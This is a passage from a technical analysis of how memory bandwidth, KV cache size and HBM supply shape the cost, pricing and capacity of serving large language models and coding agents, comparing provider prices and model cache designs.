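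Patel also asked whether a customer could pay a hundred times more for much greater speed. A smaller batch cannot provide it, because every step takes at least as long as reading the weights. On the same rack, that time plus the fixed delay is about 8 milliseconds, so even an agent with the rack to itself would get only about 125 tokens a second. Higher speeds require speculative decoding, which Pope names as the other main effect, or different hardware. OpenAI sells an Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

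Anthropic's *Pricing* lists jobs that can wait at half price. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour deadline and 40% off those with an eight-hour deadline. Pope, however, expected a slow mode to save customers little. Once a batch is large, reading the weights adds almost nothing to the cost of each token, and waiting longer does not reduce the arithmetic or cache reading that each instance needs.

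The likely reason is that operators pay for their racks around the clock and can fill quiet hours with work that can wait. The step-time equations leave out the cost of idle racks. DeepSeek's discount supports this explanation because it depends only on timing. Everything is half price outside seven peak hours on weekdays.

### Why output costs more than input

Output tokens cost exactly five times as much as input tokens on Fable 5.2, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Both kinds of token pass through the same weights and need similar arithmetic, so the price difference has to come from memory.

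In prefill, thousands of tokens share each reading of memory, so a token takes roughly as long as its arithmetic, 2 × A ÷ F. In decode, each token requires the full time to read its instance's cache, L × k ÷ M, plus a share of the time to read the weights. Patel and Pope reason that if prices follow costs, a fivefold gap between decode and prefill prices means that memory takes about five times as long as arithmetic during decode, and the arithmetic units are idle four-fifths of the time.

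The direction is surely right, but the ratio of five is weaker evidence. The true ratio depends on a model's size, its cache and the length of its context, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were the same for Anthropic's cheapest and most expensive models and for models from two other companies.

The ratio can also change while the model stays the same. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* reports a price cut in August 2026 as competition grew. Input went from $5 to $4 and output from $30 to $20, so the ratio fell from six to five. DeepSeek's ratio for V4 Pro rose that month from two to three. An earlier DeepSeek price list has the model at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output.

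### The step at 200,000 tokens

Google charges more for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The higher rate applies to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens. Pope uses this threshold to estimate the size of the model's cache.

In Pope's model, the cost of an output token stays flat up to the crossover length, where reading the cache takes as long as the arithmetic, and rises from there. A provider with only two price levels would sensibly put the step near that point. Rearranging the earlier formula for the crossover length gives the cache per token:

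k = (2 × M ÷ F) × (A ÷ L) = (1 ÷ 300) × (100 billion ÷ 200,000) ≈ 1,670 bytes

Gemini would then read about 1.7 KB of cache for each token of context. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The model has 100 billion active parameters. Pope calls this figure conjectural, and the answer changes in proportion to it.
- The hardware ratio is 300.
- The batch is so large that the time to read the weights hardly matters.
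- The chips read the whole cache at every step, as in ordinary dense attention.
- Google put the step where its costs begin to rise.

The ratio of 300 is less reliable here than for batch sizes, because nothing in the cache formula offsets the higher arithmetic speed at low precision. With the earlier figures for Blackwell, the formula would give 3.6 KB for 16-bit arithmetic and 0.8 KB for 4-bit arithmetic.

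Pope considers 1.7 KB per token plausible, though perhaps a little small. A model could reach it by sharing one set of keys and values for the full context across all its layers, a method Pope associates with the chatbot company Character.AI and Google's open Gemma models. With eight KV heads of dimension 128 and one byte per number, that shared set would take 2,048 bytes per token. Sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of its cache for each new token, could also explain the figure. In that case, 1.7 KB would be the average amount read per token of context, and the amount stored could be many times larger.

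The two open models with known caches store much more per token. Kimi K2.6 stores 35 KB, about 20 times this figure, and Llama 3 70B stores 328 KB, nearly 200 times as much. The same formula puts Kimi's crossover at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, depending on precision, and a surcharge starting there would apply to most serious work. Either Gemini reads far less cache than Kimi, or its price step is not at the crossover.

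Google's output price also conflicts with the estimate. If arithmetic were the bottleneck up to 200,000 tokens, an output token would cost about as much as an input token, but Google charges six times as much. If instead the output price just covers the cost at 200,000 tokens, and reading the cache accounts for the entire sixfold gap, the same formula gives about 10 KB per token by the author's calculation. That is within a factor of four of Kimi's figure.

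Reading the cache during decode can't explain the whole surcharge either. Above the step, the price of output rises by 50% but the price of input doubles, and the bottleneck for new input is arithmetic. Pope expects attention arithmetic to become noticeable only at millions of tokens, but for Kimi it is noticeable much sooner. In Epoch AI's figures, attention makes up about 30% of the prefill arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt, and attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 200,000 tokens, it would be about ten times the arithmetic on the weights. A surcharge on long input may therefore reflect the real cost of this arithmetic, which is not the cost Pope had in mind.

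### Surcharges that disappeared

Anthropic's prices suggest that the provider can influence where the price step falls, although jianyuh writes in reading notes on the lecture that physics determines it. In March 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* reports, the company stopped charging up to 100% extra above 200,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Better serving software may have helped, but both models were already on sale, and a price change does not alter a model's cache. Anthropic now charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on most of its models.

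Other companies now also charge the same rates for long and short contexts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input rate above 272,000 tokens, but OpenAI's current price list has a single set of rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google lists single rates for Gemini 4, and DeepSeek's rates don't depend on length either.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception, with every rate five times higher above 100,000 tokens. Pope's equation may explain this. A small model does little arithmetic per token, so reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at a shorter context than in a large model, unless the small model's cache is proportionally small. Anthropic may also want a very low headline price for short, simple jobs, where cheap models compete.

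Even at a flat rate, each output token costs the provider more when the context is long, because the hardware reads the whole cache for every token of the answer. A customer with a 900,000-token cache pays the same output price as someone with a short question, so short requests probably subsidise long ones.

### Cached input

At the time of the lecture, input already in the provider's cache usually cost a tenth of the normal price. It now costs a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, a thirtieth at DeepSeek and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

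The saving comes from skipping prefill. To rebuild a deleted cache, the server has to run every token through the model again, at 2 × A ÷ F per token. Fetching a stored cache avoids that computation, but the provider has to pay for the memory that holds it. Slower memory is cheaper, but copying the cache from it back into HBM takes longer.

Pope's rule for choosing between kinds of memory is to pick one that takes about as long to read in full as the data will be stored. Suppose a cache fills a thousandth of a device. Storing it uses a thousandth of the device for the whole storage period, and reading it out uses the entire device for a thousandth of the time a full read takes. These two uses are equal when the storage period is as long as a full read. A full read takes milliseconds for HBM and seconds for ordinary DRAM, but by Pope's estimates about a minute for flash and an hour for a spinning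 disk. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice that price for an hour. Pope infers that the two options correspond to flash and spinning disk, and was surprised to find such old technology in use.

That inference now looks doubtful. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price for its shorter option, but keeps the text for 30 minutes. Its longer option keeps the text for 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. The storage periods probably depend as much on customers' habits as on the hardware.

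For agents, the discount on cached input matters more than any other price. At Fable 5.2's rates, the median AgentX request, with 96% of its input cached, costs about 10 cents. Cached input accounts for 3 cents, new input for 6 and output for 2, with all figures rounded. Without caching, the request would cost $1.15. Even with the discount, an agent's entire history is billed again at every turn, so the total bill grows faster than the length of the job.

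### How close prices are to costs

Google's fee for storing cached text is a direct test of Pope's premise. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $4.50 an hour per million tokens. Pope uses a rental price of about $2 an hour per GPU, or $144 an hour for a GB200 rack with 13.4 TB of HBM. At that rate, $4.50 rents about 420 GB for an hour, so if the fee equaled Google's cost, each token would take up 420 KB. That is 250 times the estimate for the same model from the 200,000-token step. At least one of the two prices must be far from cost, probably the storage fee, especially if Google keeps idle caches in something cheaper than HBM.

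Token prices appear to be well above the cost of hardware too. A GB200 rack running Kimi with 8,000-token prompts can produce about 400,000 tokens a second, so the rent comes to 10 cents per million output tokens, including the processing of prompts. DeepSeek charges about $7.30 for the same mix on V4 Pro at off-peak rates without cached input. V4 Pro is the larger model, its hardware may be older or more expensive, and no operator keeps every rack full. But these differences would have to raise the cost by a factor of 70 to match the price.

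Pope's method relies on ratios between prices, so high margins would not distort its results if every price were the same multiple of cost. But margins differ between products. Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at half price until the end of November, and the storage fee seems to have a far larger margin than the tokens do. Price ratios are therefore good evidence of which resource is scarce, but poor evidence of how many bytes a model stores.

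### Why contexts stopped growing

According to Pope, context limits rose from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4, then stayed there for a year or two. Pope attributes this plateau mainly to the memory bandwidth needed to read the cache, and secondarily to the capacity needed to hold it. Attention arithmetic also grows with context, but Pope says it grows much more slowly. Pope sees no good way around the problem because HBM is not improving dramatically.

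Advertised limits are now well above that range, at a million tokens for Anthropic and DeepSeek and 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Typical use has changed less. The median coding request in AgentX was 142,000 tokens, which is within the range Pope described, though the software could have sent several times as much. The recordings are consistent with the idea that contexts settle at an affordable length, although users have other reasons to keep them short, including the price of resending them.

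Pope is right that memory bandwidth limits decode more than arithmetic does, as the 800 agents on the GB200 rack showed. In prefill, arithmetic is the tighter limit. If we scale up Epoch AI's figure for Kimi, the whole rack would take about 13 hours at its full stated speed to process 100 million tokens from scratch, with nearly all of that time spent on attention.

### A month of work in one context

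Patel chose 100 million tokens because, he argued, an AI might need that much context to have the experience of an employee who has worked with someone for a month. His argument depends on a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others that AI systems may not need to keep learning after training, because they can learn what a job requires from the text in their context.

Patel did not derive the number, but it is reasonable. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second continuously produces about 91 million tokens in 30 days. If it also read 13 new tokens for every one it wrote, as the AgentX agents did, the total would exceed a billion.

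The table gives the author's calculation of how much memory a 100-million-token context would occupy, at roughly Pope's estimate for Gemini and at Kimi's actual size. It also shows how many workers with such a context a rack could hold, and how many it could run at 35 tokens a second. The calculation assumes that the model is Kimi, that efficiency and delay are the same as before, and that each pass produces one token.

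| Cache per token | Size of one context | GB200 rack: hold | GB200 rack: run | Rubin rack: hold | Rubin rack: run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 KB | 200 GB | 64 | 17 | 101 | 47 |
| 35 KB | 3.5 TB | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

At 35 KB per token, the GB200 rack that runs 800 coding agents could run one month-long worker, and renting the rack would cost $144 an hour at Pope's price. At 2 KB per token, the rent would be about $8 an hour per worker. Some employers would pay either amount for skilled work, so memory does not rule out such workers, but it greatly reduces how many could work at once.

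If Anthropic extended its current API rates to contexts this long, storing the history once would cost $1,000, and each later request would cost $20 before the model wrote anything.

### Ways to manage with less

Patel and Pope both mention sparse attention as a possible solution. Pope says that in DeepSeek's published designs, the amount of cache read grows with the square root of the context, so going from one million tokens to 100 million would multiply the reading by 10 instead of 100. But if the server still stores every token's entry, the context takes up just as much memory, and a Rubin rack could hold only five workers at 35 KB per token. Pope adds that a model that attends to too few tokens gives worse answers, and that current context lengths may already reflect the benefit of sparse attention.

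The available alternatives avoid keeping the whole history in the cache. Anthropic offers compaction, which summarises older context as the limit approaches, and context editing, which deletes old tool calls and their results. An agent with a million-token limit would have to compact its context at least a hundred times over 100 million tokens. Information from the first day would survive only if every later summary included it.

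Saving the text in files keeps the details. At about four bytes per token, 100 million tokens of plain text take up 400 MB, and the cache is 500 to 9,000 times larger. OpenAI's file search stores the first gigabyte free and charges a quarter of a cent per search, and Anthropic's agents can keep memory files between sessions. Putting 10,000 retrieved tokens back into context costs 8 cents at Fable 5.2's input price. But the agent has to know what to look for, and it may not search for a remark from three weeks ago if nothing in its present context suggests that it matters.

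Human employees do not remember a month of work word for word either. Patel's figure applies only to a worker who needs the full record in view at every moment. Anthropic says Fable 5.2, whose context limit is a hundredth of Patel's figure, can work on engineering problems for days. The company is describing its own product, and the claim covers days rather than a month, but it suggests that summaries and files can already replace a good deal of context.

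Work can also be divided among many instances of a model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A thousand instances with 128,000 tokens each would hold 128 million tokens in total, more than Patel's worker, and at Kimi's cache size per token they would need about 4.5 TB of memory. But each instance would read only its own 4.5 GB to write a token, while Patel's single worker would read 3.5 TB.

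## Model designs that shrink the cache

The agent counts so far assume Kimi K2.6's cache of 35 KB per token. Cache size depends on the model's design, and newer designs need far less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open model from September that stores 890 bytes per token, about 1/40 as much as Kimi K2.6 and 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model.

The basic formula multiplies layers, KV heads, head dimension and bytes per value, and designers have found ways to lower each of these factors. They can also merge several tokens into one entry, or keep the whole cache and read only part of it. Each method saves memory capacity, bandwidth or both.

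### Sharing keys and values among heads

In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. Llama 2 13B works this way, with 40 heads in each of 40 layers, and its cache takes up 819,200 bytes per token. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in eight groups, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. It stores less than half as much per token as Llama 2 13B, a far smaller model.

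Sharing saves capacity and bandwidth equally, because the chip stores and reads an eighth as many bytes. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, since each query head still makes its own comparisons. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that attention in Llama 3 70B at 16 bits therefore performs 8 operations per byte read instead of 1. That is still far below the H100's threshold of about 295 operations per byte, so memory remains the bottleneck.

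Most open models use this method or a close relative. In a gallery of 138 model designs, Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts 96.

### One compressed vector per token

DeepSeek's V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention. For each token, each layer computes a latent vector of 512 numbers, from which all of its heads can derive their keys and values. The cache holds only this vector and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 69,120 bytes per token. Full keys and values for V2's 128 heads would take dozens of times as much.

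Expanding every stored vector into keys and values at each step would take a lot of arithmetic. Serving software avoids this by multiplying each head's query by that head's expansion matrix once, then comparing the result directly with the stored vectors. The answer is the same, but the vectors being compared are longer. Each head works with 576 numbers per token for the scores and 512 for the weighted sum, while ordinary heads of V2's size would use 192 and 128. This works out to 3.4 times as much arithmetic for attention during decode.

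The chip can usually handle the extra arithmetic that latent attention requires. Since all 128 heads use the same stored vector, attention performs about 240 operations for each byte read at 16 bits, close to the H100's threshold of 295. Latent attention therefore saves both memory capacity and bandwidth by using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode.

### Reading only selected tokens

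*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds sparse attention to this design. A small network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one. The model then reads the latent vectors of only the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer has few heads and works at 8-bit precision, so scoring a token takes much less compute than full attention to it.

Sparse attention reduces memory bandwidth and arithmetic, but it doesn't reduce the memory capacity the cache needs. The server has to keep every token's cache entry because a token that scores low at one step may score high at the next. The cache even grows slightly, because the indexer stores its own short key for every token.

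Moonshot made the same change in November. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads at most 2,048 positions per query in the layers where Kimi K3 reads the entire context. In a 128,000-token context, that is 1.6% of the positions.

### Windows and fixed-size states

A layer with a sliding window attends only to the most recent tokens (128 in DeepSeek's V4 models), so the server can delete the rest of that layer's cache. This saves memory capacity and bandwidth. Raschka notes that a window reduces the number of tokens the layer retains, but not the memory each one takes. Older information can still reach the current token indirectly, in diluted form, because each layer passes it one window further along. Designers therefore combine window layers with others that can attend further back.

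Linear attention replaces the cache with a state of fixed size. Kimi K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Each head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. When a token arrives, learned gates scale down parts of the matrix. The layer then looks up the matrix's value for the new key and corrects the matrix so that this key will return the new value. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens for one such head. At contexts longer than 64 tokens, the matrix takes up less memory than ordinary keys and values would, and the chip reads fewer bytes.

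The Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* reports that a mix of full attention and layers that store context in a fixed-size matrix beat full attention alone in matched comparisons, on both short and long contexts. Such a matrix cannot preserve every detail of an ever longer text, however, and Moonshot still kept 24 layers in K3 that can attend to the whole context.

The states also make it harder to reuse earlier work. A server can cut an ordinary cache at any token and continue from there, but it cannot restore a state to an earlier token because the state blends together everything the layer has processed. The server therefore has to save a copy of the state at each point an agent might return to.

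### DeepSeek's route to 890 bytes

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds token merging to these methods. Most layers of V4 Pro and V4 Flash alternate between two types. One type merges every four tokens into a single entry, using weights learned in training, and an indexer then selects at most 1,024 entries per query in V4 Pro and 512 in V4 Flash. The other type merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. In both types, every head uses the same 512-number vector as both key and value. Merging loses detail in recent text too, so each layer also keeps a sliding window of unmerged tokens. At a million tokens of context, V4 Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's, and V4 Flash's is 7%.

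V4.1 Flash also shares entries between layers. Of its 40 layers, 38 read long-range entries but only four store any. Three of these are in the first half of the network and merge tokens in pairs. The fourth is in the second half and stores one entry for each token. The other layers reuse their entries, and most of them reuse the indexer's selection as well. DeepSeek also cut the stored numbers to 4 bits, with a scale factor for each small group. The published dimensions reproduce the total, by the author's breakdown:

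main entry = 512 × 0.5 + 32 bytes of scales = 288 bytes

indexer key = 128 × 0.5 + 4 bytes of scales = 68 bytes

entries per token = 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

With a million tokens of context, the chip reads about 180 MB of the 890 MB cache for each new token, again by the author's calculation. The selected entries make up only 6 MB of that. Nearly all the rest comes from the indexers scanning every stored position, so the amount read still grows in proportion to the context. Pope's rule that the amount read in DeepSeek's designs grows with the square root of the context does not hold for this design.

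Prefill also takes less compute. The second half of the network derives its long-range cache entries from the first half's output, so most prompt tokens can skip the second half. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

### Bytes per token

The table lists models in rough order of release. It leaves out sliding windows and fixed-size states, which do not grow with the context.

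| Model | What the cache holds | Bytes per token | 128,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Keys and values for every head | 819,200 | 105 GB |
| DeepSeek V1 | Shared keys and values | 389,000 | 50 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Shared keys and values | 327,680 | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek V2 | Latent vectors | 69,120 | 8.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Shared keys and values | 516,096 | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Latent vectors, read sparsely | 50,000 | 6.4 GB |
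| Step 3.5 Flash | Shared keys and values | 184,320 | 24 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | Latent vectors at 8 bits | 35,000 | 4.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Merged entries, partly read sparsely | 5,000 | 0.64 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Merged entries, partly read sparsely | 3,600 | 0.46 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Latent vectors in 24 of 93 layers | 14,000 | 1.8 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Merged entries shared between layers, at 4 bits | 890 | 0.11 GB |
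| Kimi K3.1 Pro | As K3, read sparsely, plus indexer keys | over 14,000 | over 1.8 GB |

The Llama and DeepSeek V2 figures come from Singh, and the Step 3.5 Flash figure comes from Raschka. The author calculated the figures for DeepSeek V1, V3.2 and V4 from the ratios that DeepSeek publishes. The Kimi K3 figures assume latent vectors of the same length and precision as in K2.6.

DeepSeek's published scores show no obvious loss of quality, but they don't isolate the effect of the smaller cache. On LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, the untuned V4.1 Flash scores 45.2, V4 Flash 44.7 and V4 Pro 51.5. On the coding-agent test DeepSWE, the finished V4.1 Flash solves 74.2% of tasks and V4 Flash 54.4%. V4.1 Flash has almost twice as many weights as V4 Flash and was trained on more data, and either advantage could hide a loss of quality from the smaller cache. The developers found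 no systematic decline in their own tests, but they warn that the indexer may still select the wrong entries in situations they did not test.

### What the new designs do to a rack's limits

To compare V4.1 Flash with Kimi K2.6, which runs 800 agents on a GB200 rack, the author's derivation below uses the same rack and assumptions: 128,000 tokens of context, 35 tokens a second, 13 new input tokens per output token, and no speculative decoding. V4.1 Flash's weights take up about 0.3 TB. Each agent's cache is 117 MB, including its sliding windows, and the rack reads about 35 MB of it per step.

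capacity limit = (13.4 TB − 0.3 TB) ÷ 117 MB ≈ 112,000 agents

bandwidth limit = (4.1 TB − 0.3 TB) ÷ 35 MB ≈ 109,000 agents

arithmetic limit = (0.65 × 360 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (35 × 240 × 10⁹) ≈ 28,000 agents

The last line uses the rack's 8-bit speed, which is half its 4-bit speed. The 240 billion operations are the computation on the weights for 13 tokens of prefill and one of decode. Including attention and communication between chips would lower the result further. Nobody has published a measurement at this scale.

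A measurement of V4 Pro suggests that the pattern is right. In Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark, a GB300 rack supported about 4,100 agents with 27,000 tokens each. Their caches need about 0.6 TB of the rack's 20.7 TB. If those agents also took in 13 new tokens for each one they wrote, the same arithmetic formula gives a limit of 5,700 agents. The measured number is close to that limit and far below the limit that memory capacity would impose. The rack's total of about 100 million tokens of context is therefore similar to the total derived for Kimi K2.6, but for a different reason.

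With the newest designs, memory may no longer be the main limit on how many agents can run at once at ordinary context lengths. V4.1 Flash matches Anthropic's Opus 5 on DeepSWE but scores well below it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks require expert scientific knowledge (31.2% against 51.8%). A company that needs the stronger model has to accept that model's cache size, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the cache sizes of its models.

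### Fewer bits and fewer entries

Operators can also compress the cache of a model that has already been trained. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and eviction discards the entries that seem least likely to matter. Both save memory capacity and bandwidth. Singh, of Dell Technologies, compares these methods for Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA's B200, with 16-bit weights and 128,000-token contexts. Singh calculates upper bounds on the speedups from the number of bytes read, and takes the quality results from each method's own developers.

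| Method | Cache per instance | Speedup at batch 1 | Speedup at batch 32 | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit cache | 41.9 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | reference |
| Discard half (H2O) | 21.0 GB | 1.13 | 1.83 | 97–99% of task scores |
| Discard three quarters (SnapKV) | 10.5 GB | 1.21 | 3.12 | 96–98% of LongBench score |
| 3-bit (KVQuant) | 7.9 GB | 1.23 | 3.78 | perplexity up by less than 0.1 |
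| 2-bit (KIVI) | 5.2 GB | 1.25 | 4.82 | perplexity up by 0.03–0.3, LongBench about equal |
| 2-bit, discard half | 2.6 GB | 1.28 | 6.6 | none given |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise is a loss.

Storing the cache in 2 bits makes a single instance 1.25 times as fast and a batch of 32 instances 4.82 times as fast, because it shrinks the cache but not the weights. A single instance reads 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of cache, so eliminating the cache would speed it up by only 30%. At a batch size of 32, the caches total about 1,340 GB and make up most of the data read. The design in the last row reduces cache reads 16-fold at that batch size, but total reads only 6.6-fold, because the weights must still be read.

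Singh also gives a combined 46-fold gain in capacity. Only a factor of 16 comes from 2-bit storage and eviction. The remaining factor of 2.91 comes from assuming that eight requests share most of their text, which depends on the workload and is unrelated to compression.

The averages in the last column don't show how abruptly eviction lowers scores on tests where the model must find one particular fact. Once the entry with the answer is gone, the server must process the text again to recover it. A coding agent may face the same problem when it needs a line from a file it opened hours earlier. Singh advises against eviction whenever retrieval matters. None of the quality results in the comparison comes from a long agent task, so the loss of quality on such tasks is unknown.

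Quantizing the cache to 8 bits loses almost no quality, and quantizing it to 4 bits loses very little if the method treats unusually large values separately. Simple rounding to 2 bits raises perplexity by more than one point. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash with a 4-bit cache so that the model could adapt to it, and reports only a marginal loss of quality.

Real speedups are smaller than the bounds because the chip has to unpack compressed numbers before using them. Singh cites measurements in which unpacking added 20 to 90% to the running time on general-purpose circuits. A more elaborate form of 2-bit storage replaces small groups of numbers with references to a table of typical patterns. This preserves accuracy better than rounding, but *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it made attention slower than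 with an uncompressed cache, on an NVIDIA A800 with 1,024 tokens of context. The paper proposes a small change to the chip's buffers that reduces the overhead of these lookups. In the paper's simulations, compressing both weights and cache on such a chip made decode 1.79 times as fast as with 16-bit storage.

### Sharing a prefix among agents

Agents working for the same company often start from the same instructions and documents. The server can store the cache for that shared beginning once for all of them. In Singh's example, eight requests have 128,000 tokens each, and the first 96,000 are identical, so the server stores 352,000 tokens instead of 1,024,000. It also skips most of the prefill for later requests, so each waits 8.8 seconds for its first token instead of 25.

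In this calculation, each instance still reads the entire prefix at every step, so sharing does not speed up decode. Some attention software can read a shared prefix once for the whole batch, which saves bandwidth too.

The benefit for a team of agents depends on how each agent starts. DeepSeek's agent software lets a lead agent create a teammate with either a snapshot of the lead's history or no history. A teammate with the snapshot can use the lead's cache up to where the snapshot was taken, while one without it needs a new but much shorter cache.

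Paging, now standard in serving software, also saves only memory capacity. Older servers reserved enough memory for the longest text each request might produce, which wasted 60 to 80% of their cache space. Paged servers allocate space for a few tokens at a time and waste less than 4%.

More memory capacity alone may not increase output. In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) profiled small models on H100s and found that total output stopped growing long before the caches filled the memory, because attention had used up the memory bandwidth. For the OPT models they tested, an operator could leave up to 55 GB of a GPU's memory free with little loss of output.

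### Moving idle caches out of HBM

Moving a waiting agent's cache to ordinary DRAM or flash frees HBM capacity but doesn't save bandwidth, since the cache must be moved back before the agent writes again. For Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, Singh calculates that a B200 would take 25 seconds to recompute the cache, but 0.66 seconds to fetch it over a standard PCIe link. That link has 1/125 of the bandwidth of the B200's HBM, so it is far too slow for decode to read the cache over it directly.

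Smaller caches make such moves practical between tool calls. V4.1 Flash's long-range cache for 128,000 tokens is 114 MB, which the same link could deliver in about 2 milliseconds. The median pause in the AgentX recordings is nearly four seconds, so with similar pauses a server could move an agent's cache out and back during almost every one.

Sliding-window entries are unmerged and exist in every layer, so storing them for all tokens would take about eight times as much space as storing V4's merged entries. To resume from any point, a server must either keep many of them or recompute them. In V4.1, DeepSeek stores long-range entries on flash drives for at least 72 hours, but keeps window entries in ordinary DRAM for only a few minutes. If the window entries have expired, the server recomputes approximate values from the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that the approximation barely affected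 the answers.

This overhead may partly explain why V4 Pro's cache used about seven times as much memory per token in the AgentX results as the table lists. The server with eight B300s had about 1,500 GB for caches and room for 43 million tokens of V4 Pro's context, or about 35 KB per token. Duplicate copies on several GPUs could account for the rest of the difference, because a single vector that serves all heads cannot be divided among GPUs by head. Operators running V4 Pro on ordinary servers may therefore gain much less room than the table suggests.

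### Where the savings go

A company whose model needs less cache per token can run more agents, give each one a longer context, or switch to a larger model. Moonshot used much of the memory it saved to run a larger model. Kimi (2026) presents K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. SemiAnalysis lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, compared with 32 billion for K2.6.

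By the earlier bandwidth formula, a GB200 rack could run about 800 K2.6 agents at 35 tokens a second, or about 2,000 if K2.6 had K3's cache design. It could run about 1,450 agents on K3 itself, because reading K3's weights uses so much of the rack's bandwidth in each step. That is still nearly twice as many as K2.6, but K3 also needs more than three times as much arithmetic on the weights for each token, so the real gain is probably smaller.

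DeepSeek divided its savings differently, using some for a larger model and some for longer contexts. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, up from 284 billion in V4 Flash. The larger figure excludes a lookup table that the server can keep in ordinary DRAM. V4.1 Flash still uses fewer active parameters than V4 Flash during prefill, which dominates agent work. When DeepSeek raised the context limit in training to a million tokens, the model continued to improve on very long tasks, which gives developers a reason to let contexts grow.

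On the GB200 rack, contexts could grow with little reduction in the number of agents. At the arithmetic limit of 28,000 agents, V4.1 Flash's caches would fill only about a quarter of the HBM. With the same memory per token, the 100-million-token context that Patel proposed for a month of work would take up 89 GB. The rack could hold nearly 150 contexts of that size, compared with three under Kimi K2.6's design. But V4.1 Flash supports only a million tokens, and there is no evidence that its indexers would find the right entries among a hundred times as many.

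Running more agents can also improve results. In DeepSeek's preliminary tests, teams of V4.1 Flash agents did better than single agents at every time limit. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, teams succeeded in 30% of attempts within eight hours, compared with 20% for single agents. The comparison controlled for time but not computing power, so it does not show that teams use computing power more efficiently.

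Demand has already used up at least some of these savings. Around the launch of K3, Kimi stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

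## The HBM shortage of 2026

New model designs let each rack serve more agents, but companies also want more racks, and the supply of HBM limits how many they can buy. Three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American chip designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025.

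### How HBM is made

Memory makers produce DRAM on wafers, round slices of silicon that they cut into chips called dies. For HBM, they stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die. Thin vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry data and power through the stack. Conventional packaging can't fit enough wires between the processor and its memory, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts several stacks beside the processor on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring.

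The wires matter because all of a processor's data has to enter through its edges. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gave figures for the memory in NVIDIA's Rubin in a March 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. One stack has 2,048 data connections along about 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. Each connection makes around 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of about 2.5 TB/s. Ordinary DDR5 memory connected along the same edge would deliver between 0.06 and 0.13 TB/s.

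### Three times the silicon

Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni said at the Hot Chips conference in August that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of DDR5. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* attributes the difference to the space needed for vias and to the number of banks, blocks of memory cells that can work in parallel. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, and running so many at once takes extra area for data paths and power. Sreeramaneni said the difference grows with each generation and that Micron could close it only by giving up performance.

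Figures from the market research firm TrendForce support the ratio. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2026, HBM will take up 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers but provide only 9% of all DRAM bits. The other 78% of wafers provide 91% of the bits. By the author's calculation, an ordinary wafer therefore yields 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer:

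(91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22) ≈ 2.9

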